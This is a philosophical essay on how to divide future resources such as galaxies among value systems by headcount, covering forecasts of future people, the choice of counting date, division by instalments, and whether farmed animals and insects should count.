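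Many philosophers respond to the non-identity problem by giving up the idea that a bad choice must be bad for somebody. They judge outcomes by the total well-being in them, whoever enjoys it. This explains why the community should have conserved its resources. It also gives the living a reason to choose a good division, but no reason to tally anyone's values. Tännsjö proposes a similar solution, in which a democracy deciding about the distant future stops trying to add up interests and uses its procedures to help the living find the morally right answer.

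### Protection, inheritance and a place in the tally

A woman born 400 years from now could matter to the division in several ways. She is a moral patient whose life the settlement could make good or miserable. She may later be one of a share's holders, helping to run a galaxy that belongs to her value system. Officials may also count her today as a predicted adherent of value system A, B or C.

Rights, safety rules and limits on cruelty can protect her as a patient without giving her a unit in the count. *Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People* offers an argument for her role as a later holder. It treats taking turns as a key part of democracy, so that people who govern now accept in principle that others, including future generations, will govern after them. On this view, the first holders of a galaxy should expect their successors to use it differently. This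 gives her a real say once she is alive, and nobody has to predict her views. But she can influence only the galaxies that her community received in the original division.

Only the tally would let her influence the original division, and there her influence depends entirely on what somebody predicts she will believe.

### Two forecasts for 100 billion people

At 130 million births a year, 100 billion people would be born in about 770 years. Suppose one forecaster expects 20% of them to hold A, 40% to hold B and 40% to hold C, because she thinks inherited religion will decline and concern for animals will spread. Another expects 60%, 10% and 30%, because A's holders have large families and he thinks most of their descendants will also hold A.

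| Who is counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living people, children under their parents' view | 55% | 8.75% | 36.25% |
| The living and 100 billion future people, first forecast | 22.6% | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| The living and 100 billion future people, second forecast | 59.6% | 9.9% | 30.5% |

In the first forecast, A has 4.4 billion living holders and 20 billion future ones, for a total of 24.4 billion out of 108 billion. Future people make up 92.6% of the enlarged count, so the forecaster in effect sets the shares. Moving one percentage point of future people from one value system to another moves almost a full percentage point of all resources. Between the two forecasts, A's allocation differs by 370 of a thousand galaxies, and B's share differs by a factor of nearly four.

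If the future population were larger, the views of people now alive would have even less influence. With a hundred trillion future people and the first forecast, they would have almost none, and A would receive 20.003%.

Neither forecaster could know enough to justify that much influence. Someone in the 1250s who tried to predict today's values would have known nothing of the Reformation, the Enlightenment or the movement against slavery. John and MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* lists uncertainty about future people's preferences as one reason governments neglect the long term, and proposes public research institutes to study long-term trends. Such institutes might improve forecasts of births for the next few decades, but they could not predict how many people will hold B in 2700.

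The size of the future population is also uncertain, and using an expected number, as Greaves and MacAskill do, can distort a headcount. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody is born after the count and an even chance that 200 billion people are. The expected number is 100 billion, which gives A 22.6% under the first forecast. But if nobody else is born, only the people alive at the count will ever use the resources, and they would have given A 55%. If 200 billion are born, counting them gives A 21.3%. These two shares average 38.2%. Officials would have to choose between 22.6% and 38.2% even if they agreed about every probability and every future view.

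### A division that creates its own supporters

Better forecasting would not help if future people's values depend on how the living divide the resources. People tend to absorb the values of the community that raises them, and the division determines which communities can grow.

Suppose the officials adopt the first forecast and assign 226 of a thousand galaxies to A, 377 to B and 397 to C. Settlers start schools and raise families there. Over the next 770 years, 100 billion people are born, of whom 20% hold A, 40% B and 40% C. The forecast was exactly right, and a recount would give the same division.

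Suppose the same officials had adopted the second forecast and assigned 596 galaxies to A, 99 to B and 305 to C. A's communities are much larger this time, and of the 100 billion people born, 60% hold A, 10% B and 30% C. This forecast is also exactly right, and a recount would again confirm the division.

Each division produces the population that justifies it, just as each of Tännsjö's policies produces people who are glad it was adopted. The officials cannot choose between the forecasts by their accuracy, because whichever one they adopt will come true.

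The seriousness of this circularity depends on how closely future people's views follow the division of resources. A's share of the galaxies differs by 37 percentage points between the two divisions, and its share of the future population differs by 40, so views respond slightly more than one for one in this example. If views did not respond to the division at all, there would be a single correct forecast and no circularity.

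In an intermediate case, future people always divide among the value systems in exactly the same proportions as the galaxies do. The only division of the galaxies that would then match a recount of living and future people together is 55%, 8.75% and 36.25%. Those are the shares of the living alone, so counting future people would have changed nothing. If the officials counted only future people, every possible division would match the recount, including one that gave everything to A.

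A forecaster could try to avoid the circularity by predicting what people would believe if no division took place, or if each value system had the same number of galaxies. But he would then count people who will never exist instead of those who will. Someone would also have to choose the imaginary starting point, and an equal split would help B, which has the fewest living holders.

### Speaking for the unborn

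Since nobody can survey future people, Baum concludes that proxies may be the only way to find out their values. He warns that different ways of choosing proxies could produce very different results. *Institutions for Future Generations* lists proposals for ordinary politics, such as a body of guardians who would cast votes for future people, and a system that would give some or all voters an extra vote to use on behalf of future generations. Other writers have suggested reserving seats in parliament for future generations. Tännsjö objects that the occupants of those seats would not be representatives in the normal sense, because the people they speak for could never hold them to account.

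John and MacAskill suggest a futures assembly of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot, who would serve for about two years and advise the government on long-term issues. It would resemble the Irish citizens' assembly of 2016, whose discussions led to a referendum on abortion. They also propose that legislators publish an assessment of how a law will affect later generations. A more ambitious idea is an upper house whose only duty would be to pursue the well-being of future people.

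According to Barrett and Schmidt, some places already have ombudsmen for the future, officials who take up the interests of later generations. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill think these cases suggest that offices with strong powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle.

These institutions could be useful when the future is divided. Almost anyone born 400 years from now will want to live in safety, have enough resources and be able to correct the mistakes of earlier generations. An ombudsman can defend those interests without knowing whether that person will hold A, B or C. For example, the ombudsman could oppose a plan that risks extinction, or insist that the inhabitants of every galaxy be free to leave.

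He has no comparable basis for assigning her unit. Suppose an assembly drawn by lot from the adults of the example society has to cast 100 billion units for future people, and each member sincerely believes that later generations will come to see things as he does. The assembly would give 50% of the units to A, 10% to B and 40% to C. Adding the units of the living gives A 50.4%, B 9.9% and C 39.7%, almost exactly the shares among today's adults, so the present adults would have voted in place of the future people on the list.

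The upper house that John and MacAskill describe has an incentive meant to prevent this sort of self-interest. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out some decades later, perhaps as judged by the house then in power. Those later members' pensions would be set the same way, so each house would have a reason to look further ahead. This could improve decisions about pandemics or climate change, where later members can see who suffered. It would work badly for a tally of values, because members who gave most of the galaxies to A might be judged by successors who had grown up in A's communities and thought the decision wise.

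If officials divide the resources in instalments, people can state their own views as they come of age, so nobody has to cast units for them.

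## Counting at one date or adding up over time

In the example society, A receives 55% if officials count everyone alive today, 87.6% if they add the dead, and 22.6% if they instead add 100 billion future people under the first forecast. Nobody changes her mind between these counts. They differ only in the period they cover, so the choice of period needs its own defence.

### Four rules and what each treats as equal

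A snapshot count lists everyone alive on a chosen date and gives one unit to the value system each person holds then. A cumulative count to date lists everyone who has lived up to that date. A cumulative count over all time adds everyone who will live afterwards. Both cumulative counts give each person one unit, however long she lives. A life-years count gives a value system one unit for each year a person holds it, so a person who lives to 75 adds 75 units and one who dies at 25 adds 25.

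For any value system, let *h*(*t*) be the number of its holders alive in year *t* and *N*(*t*) the total population that year. Its snapshot share is *h*(*t*)/*N*(*t*). Its life-years share is the sum of *h*(*t*) divided by the sum of *N*(*t*), with both sums taken over every year in the period. The life-years share is therefore an average of the yearly snapshot shares, weighted by each year's population. A cumulative count is not such an average, because it counts each person only once, even someone who appears in eighty yearly snapshots.

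| Rule | Equal unit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot today | A person alive on the date | 55% | 8.75% | 36.25% |
| Cumulative to date | A person who has ever lived | 87.6% | 1.5% | 10.8% |
| Cumulative over all time, first forecast | A person who ever lives | 56.6% | 19.2% | 24.2% |
| Life-years to date | A year of life | 87.1% | 1.6% | 11.3% |

The all-time count covers 218 billion people: 110 billion dead, 8 billion living and 100 billion future people. A has 99 billion holders among the dead, 4.4 billion among the living and 20 billion among future people, for a total of 123.4 billion, or 56.6%. This is close to A's share today only because the many dead who held A happen to offset the many future people who will not. B's share more than doubles. Under the second forecast A would receive 75%, and under the first forecast with a trillion future people it would receive 27.1%.

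The life-years figures count only the years lived so far, assuming 25 for each dead person and 31 for each living person. That gives 2,750 billion years for the dead and 248 billion for the living. The result is close to the per-person count because 25 and 31 are similar. Over all time, if people now alive reach 75 on average and future people reach 80, A's share falls from 56.6% per person to 38.8% by life-years, because future people live more than three times as long as the dead did and most of them hold B or C. If future people lived for a thousand years each, A would receive 22.1%.

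One argument for counting years comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher William MacAskill, described in *Aggregative principles of social justice*. A social planner expects to live every life, past, present and future, one after another. She would not emit dangerous pollution, because she would suffer from it herself many millennia later. She would spend more time in long lives than in short ones, so a year is a natural unit for her. But the experiment is about benefits and harms, so it gives her a reason to make every life go well but no obvious reason to give her years as a Bronze Age farmer any weight in deciding how distant galaxies are used.

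Counting years also gives a woman who died at 25 a third of the weight of a neighbour who reached 75, so she loses most of her say as well as fifty years of life. But it handles infant deaths better than counting persons does. A baby who died in her first week adds almost nothing to the total, so it hardly matters whose view officials ascribe to her.

### Someone who held A for forty years and C for twenty

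A woman might hold view A for forty years and then view C for the last twenty years of her life. A snapshot needs no extra rule to count her, because it uses the view she holds on the date. A life-years count gives forty units to A and twenty to C. A cumulative count has only one unit for her whole life, so officials need an extra rule to assign it. They could give it to her last view, give it to the view she held longest, or split it two to one between A and C.

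The choice can change the shares a lot. Suppose a tenth of the 99 billion dead counted towards A had moved to C for the last third of their adult lives.

| Rule for people who changed their minds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view held longest | 87.6% | 1.5% | 10.8% |
| Divide the unit by time | 84.8% | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| The last view | 79.2% | 1.5% | 19.2% |

Bostrom's proposal to weight a desire by how long someone held it favours dividing a person's unit among the views she held. Giving the whole unit to her last view seems better if she thought the matter over. If she left A because she came to believe it was mistaken, giving A two-thirds of her unit counts her in favour of something she rejected. Relying on her last considered view matches the rule for dementia, and a deathbed conversion under pressure would need similar checks.

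This makes no practical difference for most of the dead, since nobody knows their first view or their last. Among the living, enough people change their views to matter. Pew Research Center attributes the shrinking Christian share of the world's population to the many Christians leaving religion altogether. Only net movement affects a count taken at one date. If 200 million people move from A to C and 200 million move from C to A, the shares don't change.

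### The case for a snapshot

A count taken at one date covers a fixed set of people. It is unaffected by births that occur while officials debate, or by revisions to ancient birth rates, which could add a billion people to a cumulative total. Most of the people counted can also say what they think and correct officials who misclassify them, which people from the Bronze Age or the year 2700 cannot do.

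The people on the list also have to live together under the settlement. It binds them, and they have the power to disrupt it. Both are grounds for standing, and both support counting the people alive when the settlement takes effect, which might be several years after the designers begin work.

Counting people at one date is also easier to explain. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project proposed delaying the development of superintelligence to 2040. The epilogue to its scenario, *AI 2040*, gives people tickets to resources in space, and a commenter under the announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, puts the expected value of each ticket at a ten-billionth of everything humanity could reach. Another commenter there treats it as a requirement that one paragraph can convince a fairly smart reader that the plan is reasonable. "One ticket for everyone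 alive" takes only a sentence to state, whereas readers would need a long explanation of birth rates to judge whether a cumulative count was fair.

### Why that date?

In an online exchange about giving everyone now alive an equal share of the universe's computing power, one commenter compared the idea to the original American colonists dividing up all future wealth in 1700. Some families would have kept their wealth concentrated by having few children or leaving everything to the eldest son, while others would have split theirs among many children in each generation. Despite the equal start, their descendants would have ended up extremely unequal. The commenter asked what was so special about people today that the distribution should start again from them.

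The arithmetic supports the worry. Suppose two families receive equal estates, and one doubles in size every generation while the other stays the same. After ten generations, each member of the growing family has about a thousandth as much as each member of the other. The same happens when shares belong to value systems. If A's population grew fourfold after the division while B's stayed the same, each holder of A would have a quarter as much as before.

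A defender can say that A's parents chose to have those children knowing what they could leave them, but the children had no say in it. The comparison also raises the question of who would have been on the list in 1700, which the commenter did not mention. The colonists were a small minority of the people who have since lived in the United States, and they would hardly have counted the Native Americans around them or the Africans they enslaved. A count of everyone alive today would include all living humans, but it would still leave out people born later.

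The other participant answered that people now alive are special because they control who comes into existence later. The commenter replied that the vast majority have almost no such control, and that most people seem to want a society that taxes permanent fortunes to benefit newcomers. If most people do want that, the holders of each value system could agree to make room for later arrivals, even though a snapshot division doesn't require them to.

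Real populations can shift noticeably within ten years. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed more than 2,700 censuses and surveys and found that Christians made up 28.8% of the world's population in 2020, 1.8 percentage points less than in 2010. If religions stood in for value systems, Christians would receive 306 of a thousand galaxies under a 2010 count and 288 under a 2020 count. Their share fell even though their number rose by 122 million, because the rest of the world grew faster. The number of Muslims rose by 347 million, and by 2020 they were 25.6% of the world's population, according to The Siasat Daily's *Global religious landscape shift*.

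These changes have different causes, which may not deserve the same response. Christians lost ground partly because people left the religion, and a later count that reflects such decisions has some claim to be better informed than an earlier one. The Siasat Daily gives a young population and high fertility as a major reason for the growth of Islam, but larger families are not evidence that a view is better. A snapshot does not distinguish between these causes. If it includes only adults, it also misses the effect of births until the children grow up. If officials waited until all the children in the example society had grown up, and nobody died or changed her mind in the meantime, A's share among adults would rise from 50% to 55%.

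Past violence also affects how large each group is at any later date. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that Indigenous peoples would be a much larger part of humanity, and perhaps a large majority in the Americas, had genocide not occurred. He concedes that imported diseases make the missing population hard to estimate. Indigenous peoples also tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, so their losses have probably lowered support for something like B. He argues that anyone who counts current humans and ignores this in effect accepts that "might makes right".

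A cumulative count only partly corrects for colonial killings. It would include the people whom colonists killed, but not the descendants those people would have had. An earlier snapshot, say from 1491, would include those victims but omit nearly everyone else with a claim. Any date would also come after earlier wrongs. Because several dates are defensible, designers could calculate the result for each and choose the one they prefer. Baum points out, about standing in general, that someone can pick an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason.

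### A past date, today, or a date announced in advance

Besides the designers' own bias, another danger is that everyone else may respond to the date once they know it. In Baum's starkest case, one country invests in AI and another in weapons. The first builds a powerful AI system that will follow the values of all current humans. The second kills everyone in the first, and the system then follows the values of the killers. He adds that an attacker could miscalculate. Countries considered nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered that it could cause a nuclear winter, which would harm the attacker as well.

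| Date of the snapshot | What a movement can still do | Main drawback or benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years ago | Lobby for a favourable date, or misreport what people believed then | Omits everyone born since |
| Today, without notice | Misstate views, or dispute the rules | Gives nobody time to think about the question |
| Ten years from now, with notice | Raise more children, persuade, suppress or kill rivals, make copies | Gives everybody time to think about the question |

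An announced date is by far the easiest to exploit. If A's 3 billion adults had one extra child for every three adults before the count, A would gain a billion people and its share would rise from 55% to 60%. Governments have tried to shape populations for smaller rewards. Baum mentions fertility policies that aim to preserve a majority, and the forced sterilisation of minorities in many countries.

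This has much less effect on the cumulative count to date, where the same billion children would raise A's share only from 87.6% to 87.7%. The difference between the counts is greatest for murder. If attackers killed all 2.9 billion holders of C before a snapshot, C would receive nothing and A would receive 86.3%. Under a cumulative count, the victims would still be counted and C would keep its 10.8%. A life-years count falls in between, because it includes the years the victims had lived but not the years they would have lived. This is an advantage of cumulative counts, but officials can get most of it without counting people who lived in the Bronze Age.

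They can do so by using two dates. A past date fixes the list, so nobody can add to it by having children or making copies. A later date fixes the views, which gives people on the list time to learn about the question and argue over it. They can register a view at once and revise it until the second date. If a person dies in between, her unit stays with the view she last registered, so killing her achieves nothing unless the killer expected her to change sides.

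People could still gain from propaganda and forced conversion under this arrangement. Baum does not want to rule out every attempt to change minds, since ethical argument and teaching also do so, and he regards open debate as part of how people arrive at their values. He concludes that somebody needs a standard for telling good influence from bad, and that this standard cannot come from the count. The two-date rule at least limits the problem to influence over people already on the list, but children born after the first date have no units.

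### Division by instalments

Officials can include those children by dividing only part of the resources at first and the rest according to later snapshots. In the simplest version, they distribute half today and the other half after a later count. Suppose that count finds 35% for A, 25% for B and 40% for C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's count | 55% | 8.75% | 36.25% |
| Later count | 35% | 25% | 40% |
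| Final share, half from each | 45% | 16.9% | 38.1% |

No one has to predict the later shares, and a mistake in the first round, such as leaving out a class that deserved standing, affects only half of the resources.

A 2026 LessWrong reply to *AI 2040*, the same one that proposes banning people from selling their space resources, reports that the scenario's supplement on space governance suggests a scheme of this kind. A tenth of the resources would be distributed immediately, another tenth after 100 years, a third tenth after 1,000 years, and so on. If the wait kept growing tenfold, the tenth instalment would come after ten billion years. The reply instead proposes dividing the resources by distance. Everything within 1,000 light-years would be allocated first, and each further shell of 1,000 light-years would be left to a later competition or civic process.

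Distance is a sensible guide because nobody can use the far shells soon, but the shells hold very different amounts. If resources were spread evenly through space and there were ten shells of equal thickness, the first would contain a thousandth of the total and the last 27%. People alive today would determine how almost none of the total is divided under that rule, and how a tenth of it is divided under the other rule. The weight given to each date matters as much as the date. In the two-stage example, distributing 90% now would give A 53%, and distributing 10% now would give it 37%. The people who set those weights are all alive now, and in the example most of them hold A.

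Dividing the future in instalments also gives up equality between people of different periods. If 8 billion people divide the first 500 of a thousand galaxies and 100 billion divide the other 500, each person in the first group directs 12.5 times as much as each person in the second. This protects the living from being vastly outnumbered, as they would be in an all-time count, but it is hard to call it one unit per head. Anyone who lives through both counts is also counted twice. Officials could limit the second count to newcomers, but people from the first could not then register a change of mind.

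Later snapshots are still partly subject to the circularity that affects forecasts of future people. A's communities would get the larger part of the first instalment and could use it to raise the next generation before the second. How much this matters depends on how long views last. One commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A* would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept the same dogma for more than a few hundred years. Another asks what would stop believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and expects others to imitate the practice once somebody starts it. If the second commenter is right, an early instalment could determine most of the later ones. The reply to *AI 2040* similarly notes that people might use the resources they already hold to enhance themselves before the next contest. It answers that officials can correct a flaw between rounds, which they could not do after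 a single division.

Somebody must guard the undivided part in the meantime. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company with a temporary technological lead could grab resources in the solar system that nobody yet owns. For more distant resources, Forethought's essay on galactic anarchy develops the *AI 2040* supplement's idea that every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent guard to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Such guards could also protect an undivided reserve, but they would have to be extremely hard to overrule, and the essay acknowledges that installing them would itself be a form of lock-in.

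Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a modest precedent for settling part of a question first. It began under interim agreements. According to *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, negotiations for definitive agreements began after five years, and those agreements came into force four years later. The temporary status of the first agreements helped to persuade other countries to join. A group that expects to grow might accept a poor first instalment for the same reason, while a group that expects to shrink would press for as much as possible to be divided at once.

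### The same period for every class

Whichever rule officials adopt, they must apply it over the same period to every class of beings. Suppose A's holders listed all their ancestors while B and C listed only their living members. A would have 103.4 billion of 107 billion heads, or 96.6%. The mistake is obvious in this example, but it is harder to see when the classes are different kinds of beings and their numbers come from different sources, some giving the population on one date and others the number born each year.

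Suppose there are two classes, each with a constant population of one billion. Members of the first live for a hundred years and members of the second for one. A snapshot gives a billion of each. Counting life-years over a century also gives equal totals, 100 billion for each class. A cumulative count over the same century gives 2 billion of the first class, a billion alive at the start and a billion born later, and 101 billion of the second. Someone could defend each of these rules, but an official who took the first class from a snapshot and the second from the cumulative count would report a ratio of 101 to 1 between two groups that were equally numerous on every day of the century.

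The requirement does not oblige officials to count the dead or the unborn. They may exclude dead humans for lacking a sufficient claim, provided they exclude the dead of every other class for the same reason. If the division is made in instalments, each round must use a single date for everyone on its list.

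## Nonhuman animals

About 30 billion farmed land animals are alive on any one day, nearly four for every living person. Officials could list them all by using the same date for every class, but they would not know how to assign the animals' units, because each unit must go to a value system and it is doubtful that an animal such as a hen has one.

### Interests, preferences and views

A hen has interests, because her life can go well or badly for her. She also has preferences. For example, she would rather scratch in loose earth than stand on wire. Some animals hold stubbornly to their preferences. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, cite the historian Jason Hribal's records of zoo, circus and laboratory animals that tried to escape, attacked people, damaged property or stopped working, sometimes after long periods under human management.

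Endorsing a view of how the future should go is different from having preferences. Someone who holds such a view can ask whether it is a good one and can apply it to places she will never visit. A hen's liking for loose earth concerns the ground under her feet and does not favour A, B or C. She is a moral patient with preferences, but on this evidence she is not a value holder. The line is harder to draw for other primates. Baum notes that their abilities approach ours and that campaigns such as the Great Ape Project have sought legal standing for them on that basis. But a chimpanzee could be clever and sociable and still have no view about what should happen in distant galaxies.

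Yudkowsky's definition of CEV calls for people's wishes to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". A smoker, for example, can want her craving for cigarettes left out of the calculation. A dog has no wish about how its wishes should be extrapolated, so critics say that asking for its CEV makes no sense.

Moret replies in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that people cannot work out their own extrapolated wishes either. A superintelligence would build a detailed model of each mind and give the model more knowledge and time to think, without altering the brain. It could do the same for a squirrel, and the improved model could then reflect on its goals.

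This may show that the procedure is possible, but not whose view it would produce. A woman already has standards for telling a good reason from a bad one, and a model of her can start from those. The squirrel provides only tastes and fears, so someone else would have to decide how a reflective squirrel reasons, and different decisions could lead to different views about the galaxies. Moret admits that we have no idea what the squirrel's extrapolated preferences would be.

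A headcount uses the views beings hold now, so it can't use the views an animal might hold after being improved. Baum notes that cows and frogs cannot answer a questionnaire. Researchers can watch them or scan their brains, but would need sweeping assumptions to infer an ethical view from the results. Behaviour is also a poor guide outside the surroundings in which a species evolved. For example, a fish that looks after itself in a river may act in ways that kill it in a tank.

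### A share for a being with interests alone

A trustee could hold galaxies for hens, as trustees hold money for a child, but the size of the animals' share would be a problem. If the count included 30 billion animals and 8 billion people, the animals' trustee would receive 789 of a thousand galaxies.

Hens need food, space, company and freedom from pain. If the average farmed animal needed 100 watts to live well, all 30 billion would need 3 terawatts, which is less than a third of what Tomasik says humanity used in the 1970s and a tiny fraction of the output of one star. After meeting every need, the trustee would still have almost all of the 789 galaxies and would have to choose a purpose for them. He could know everything about hens and still not know what that purpose should be. A hen's interests give her a claim to as much as she needs for decent conditions, but not to a fixed fraction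 of the universe.

Officials could also list hens and leave their units blank, as they would for an adult who has never been able to form a view. That would be consistent, but it would not change the shares or protect the hens.

### Moret's argument for including all sentient beings

Moret proposes Sentientist CEV, in which a superintelligence would do what all sentient beings, present and future, would agree they wanted if they had much longer to think in better circumstances. The extrapolation would include future beings once they existed, much as a division by instalments would include newcomers.

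He begins with Baum's point that designers must choose whose wishes to include. He adds that those left out then matter only as far as those included care about them. Defenders of a human-only CEV can accept both claims, since they expect people to care enough about those left out.

Moret's next premise is an analogy. Suppose the designers extrapolated only the wishes of the chief executive whose laboratory built the AI, or only those of men. The men might, after enough thought, want women's interests to count equally. We would still reject the plan, because they might not, and women would suffer for the mistake. He argues that a human-only CEV takes the same risk with other sentient beings.

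The analogy is good evidence that exclusion is dangerous, but weaker evidence for his remedy. Women left out of the extrapolation would lose both protection and a say on questions they have views about. A squirrel would lose only the protection, which an enforceable rule against cruelty could restore.

Moret then argues that animals face worse odds than the women would. People tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and they already inflict immense suffering on farmed animals for taste. If men had treated women that way, we would have less confidence in what men would want on reflection. Factory farming is strong evidence of what people tolerate now but weaker evidence of their extrapolated wishes, because many people know little about farms and extrapolation would supply that knowledge.

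Moret's last premise concerns the scale of possible suffering. Settlers who love nature might spread wildlife to other planets, or accidentally carry microbes that would eventually evolve into sentient animals. Researchers might run simulations detailed enough to contain suffering creatures. Such populations could continue without anyone maintaining them, whereas suffering humans would resist, ask for help or stop having children. Moret concludes that even a small chance of suffering on this scale is a very strong reason to include the potential victims from the start. He would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

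He acknowledges that small chances of disaster also count against his own proposal. A system built to value many kinds of mind might create enormous numbers of them and misjudge their suffering, or pursue the opposite of its goal because of a mistake. Trying to impose Sentientist CEV on people who prefer the human version could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off. He therefore leaves open whether anyone should try to implement Sentientist CEV.

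Moret also answers Yudkowsky's worry that animals might have terrible wishes. A predator may want to hunt, but its prey want not to suffer, and he thinks the wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. CEV can take that strength into account. A headcount would count a fox and a rabbit equally, however strong their wishes, so the rabbits would prevail only if they outnumbered the foxes.

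### A society that is mostly indifferent

The opposing view is that human values already include whatever concern we owe to animals. Moret attributes a version of this view to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who holds that people's preferences include the well-being of animals, and that it would be hard to justify building a machine that gave animals' well-being more weight than people do.

Suppose that in the example society only the holders of B, who are 8.75% of all living people once children are included, care about animals, and everyone else stays indifferent however much they learn. If what we owe animals depends on what people would care about on reflection, the indifferent majority is making no mistake. But if a hen's pain matters whether or not anyone cares about it, human values in this society fall well short of what we owe animals. Moret's argument depends on the second position,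 which examples about what people would want cannot establish.

Animals could still do fairly well under a human-only CEV, where, according to Arbital, a strongly opposed minority would probably prevail. This is a good answer to deliberate cruelty but is less reassuring about harm that comes as a side effect. A settler who loves living on a forested planet may not mind that most of the young animals there starve, and he would lose a great deal if the forests were removed.

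Arbital itself describes a case in which a strongly opposed minority loses. In that case, 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, endorse a world where they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. The majority gets so much out of ruling over the artificial people that the minority's objections cannot outweigh it. The result would be the same if the victims were animals.

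Baum describes a more ordinary case, the robots that already manage livestock in some places. If they learned their values only from humans, they could continue the abuse of farmed animals, or make it worse by replacing farmhands who feel some empathy. Robots that also learned from the livestock might find kinder methods or, in the extreme case, conclude that the animals should go free.

In the indifferent society, Sentientist CEV protects animals better than human-only CEV, since a hen's wish to avoid pain would count even if nobody shared it. A human-only headcount protects them worst, because B's holders would receive 87.5 of a thousand equally rich galaxies, and the animals in the other 912.5 would depend on people who don't care what happens to them.

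### Buying protection

People who hold B could use part of their share for those animals, which Arbital considers fair. But Arbital assumes that a determined minority would succeed, and defends only making that minority use its own share to do so. If the future is divided by headcount, that share may be too small.

Suppose a ban on cruelty would reduce the value of each of A's and C's galaxies by 1%. B's holders could compensate them with about nine galaxies and keep 78. If the reduction were 10%, compensation would take 91 galaxies, more than B has. B could cover a loss of at most about 9.6%. B could therefore secure protection for animals if the others were truly indifferent, but perhaps not if their way of life depended on using animals, as A's inherited traditions might.

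Holders of A and C could also demand much more than the ban would cost them, since they know how badly B's holders want it. Someone with no interest in hens might open a cruel farm in the hope that B's holders would pay him to close it.

Moret objects that an arrangement can be fair among people and still be unfair to animals. Arbital includes powerless humans because leaving them out would be unfair, and Moret thinks the same reason applies to powerless animals. He adds that people in the past would have been comfortable excluding many powerless humans, so our comfort with excluding animals is poor evidence that it is fair. He is right that the bargain leaves out the animals, who have the most at stake. Nobody expects people who oppose assault to offer attackers something in return for stopping. But A and C would say this comparison assumes what they dispute, and neither Moret nor Arbital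 has an argument that would persuade someone who still doesn't care about animals after full reflection.

### Citizens, sovereigns and trustees

Political theorists have proposed ways to include animals without requiring the animals to hold a view about the future. Donaldson and Kymlicka start from the right of all animals not to be harmed or killed for human benefit. They think our other duties depend on each group's relationship to us. In their view, domesticated animals should be citizens of the societies they live in, wild animals should have sovereignty over their own territory, and undomesticated animals that live among us, such as city pigeons, should have an intermediate status as residents.

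For domesticated animals, citizenship would include public health care. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that a dog with an owner has a right to treatment, just as a child does even if her parents are supposed to look after her. In a division of the future, each society would meet the ongoing cost of this care from its own share. If A's way of life included large herds, its holders would have to pay for their care, while a galaxy without domesticated animals would have nothing to pay.

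Donaldson and Kymlicka's idea of sovereignty concerns land. They would allow no new roads, settlements or mines in wild territory, and would protect whole habitats such as reefs and watersheds. The philosophers Alasdair Cochrane and Oscar Horta doubt that predators and their prey can form a self-governing community. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that sovereignty is a tool for protecting interests, and that a lion and a gazelle both need the same grassland.

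Sovereignty would put a great deal of land on Earth off limits to A, B and C. It would reserve almost nothing elsewhere, because it protects animals who already live in a place, and nobody has found any on other planets. If settlers later took wild animals with them, those animals would acquire a claim to their new habitat, but the principle does not determine whether settlers should take them.

In *Sentientist Democracy*, Cochrane argues that political institutions should include dedicated representatives who act as trustees of animals' interests. According to a summary of his book by ShARC, an animal studies centre at Sheffield, he would not leave this work to legislators who also represent humans. Global Policy's *Book Review* adds that the trustees would represent both wild and domesticated animals, in communities whose powers depend on whom their decisions are likely to affect.

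A trustee for animals could demand limits on cruelty in every galaxy, or money for the animals' care, without claiming a share of the future for them. This arrangement suits beings who have interests but no views. But someone would have to decide how many seats the trustees get, and allocating seats by population would give the trustees of farmed animals 79% of the assembly. They would then have the same influence as if they had cast 30 billion units in the count.

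### Thirty billion units for B

The most obvious way to count animals is to have a proxy assign their units to B, because B's holders want all sentient beings to fare well. With 30 billion farmed animals included, B would have 30.7 billion of 38 billion units.

| Who is counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living people, children under their parents' view | 55% | 8.75% | 36.25% |
| Farmed animals added to B, one unit each | 11.6% | 80.8% | 7.6% |
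| Farmed animals added to B, a third of a unit each | 24.4% | 59.4% | 16.1% |
| Farmed animals added to B, a hundredth of a unit each | 53.0% | 12.0% | 34.9% |

If every animal added a full unit, each living holder of B would direct about 44 times as much as each living holder of A. B would have a majority at any weight above 0.22. Even at a weight of 0.01, it would gain 33 of a thousand galaxies.

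The period of the count matters too. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, according to data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Far fewer are alive at once, because a chicken raised for meat may live only six weeks, so several flocks pass through the same shed in a year. Adding a year's 80 billion slaughtered animals to the 8 billion people alive on one day would give B 91.7% and cut A to 5%.

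Other classes are larger still. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated in 2023 that people killed between 78 and 171 billion farmed fish in 2019. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on animal welfare, estimated in 2020 that farms raised at least a trillion insects a year, with 79 to 94 billion alive on any day. Adding 90 billion of those insects to the farmed land animals would leave A with 3.4%. A common rough estimate is that ten quintillion insects are alive, nearly all of them wild. If each insect counted as one unit, all humans together would get less than a billionth of the resources.

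Under Moret's test, any insect with a non-negligible chance of being sentient would count. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* asked whether an ant would then count equally, and complained that sentience has no clear lower limit. The evidence for sentience varies by group. Moret reports wide agreement that vertebrates are sentient and strong evidence for many invertebrates, while Baum called the research on fish inconclusive.

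### What welfare ranges measure

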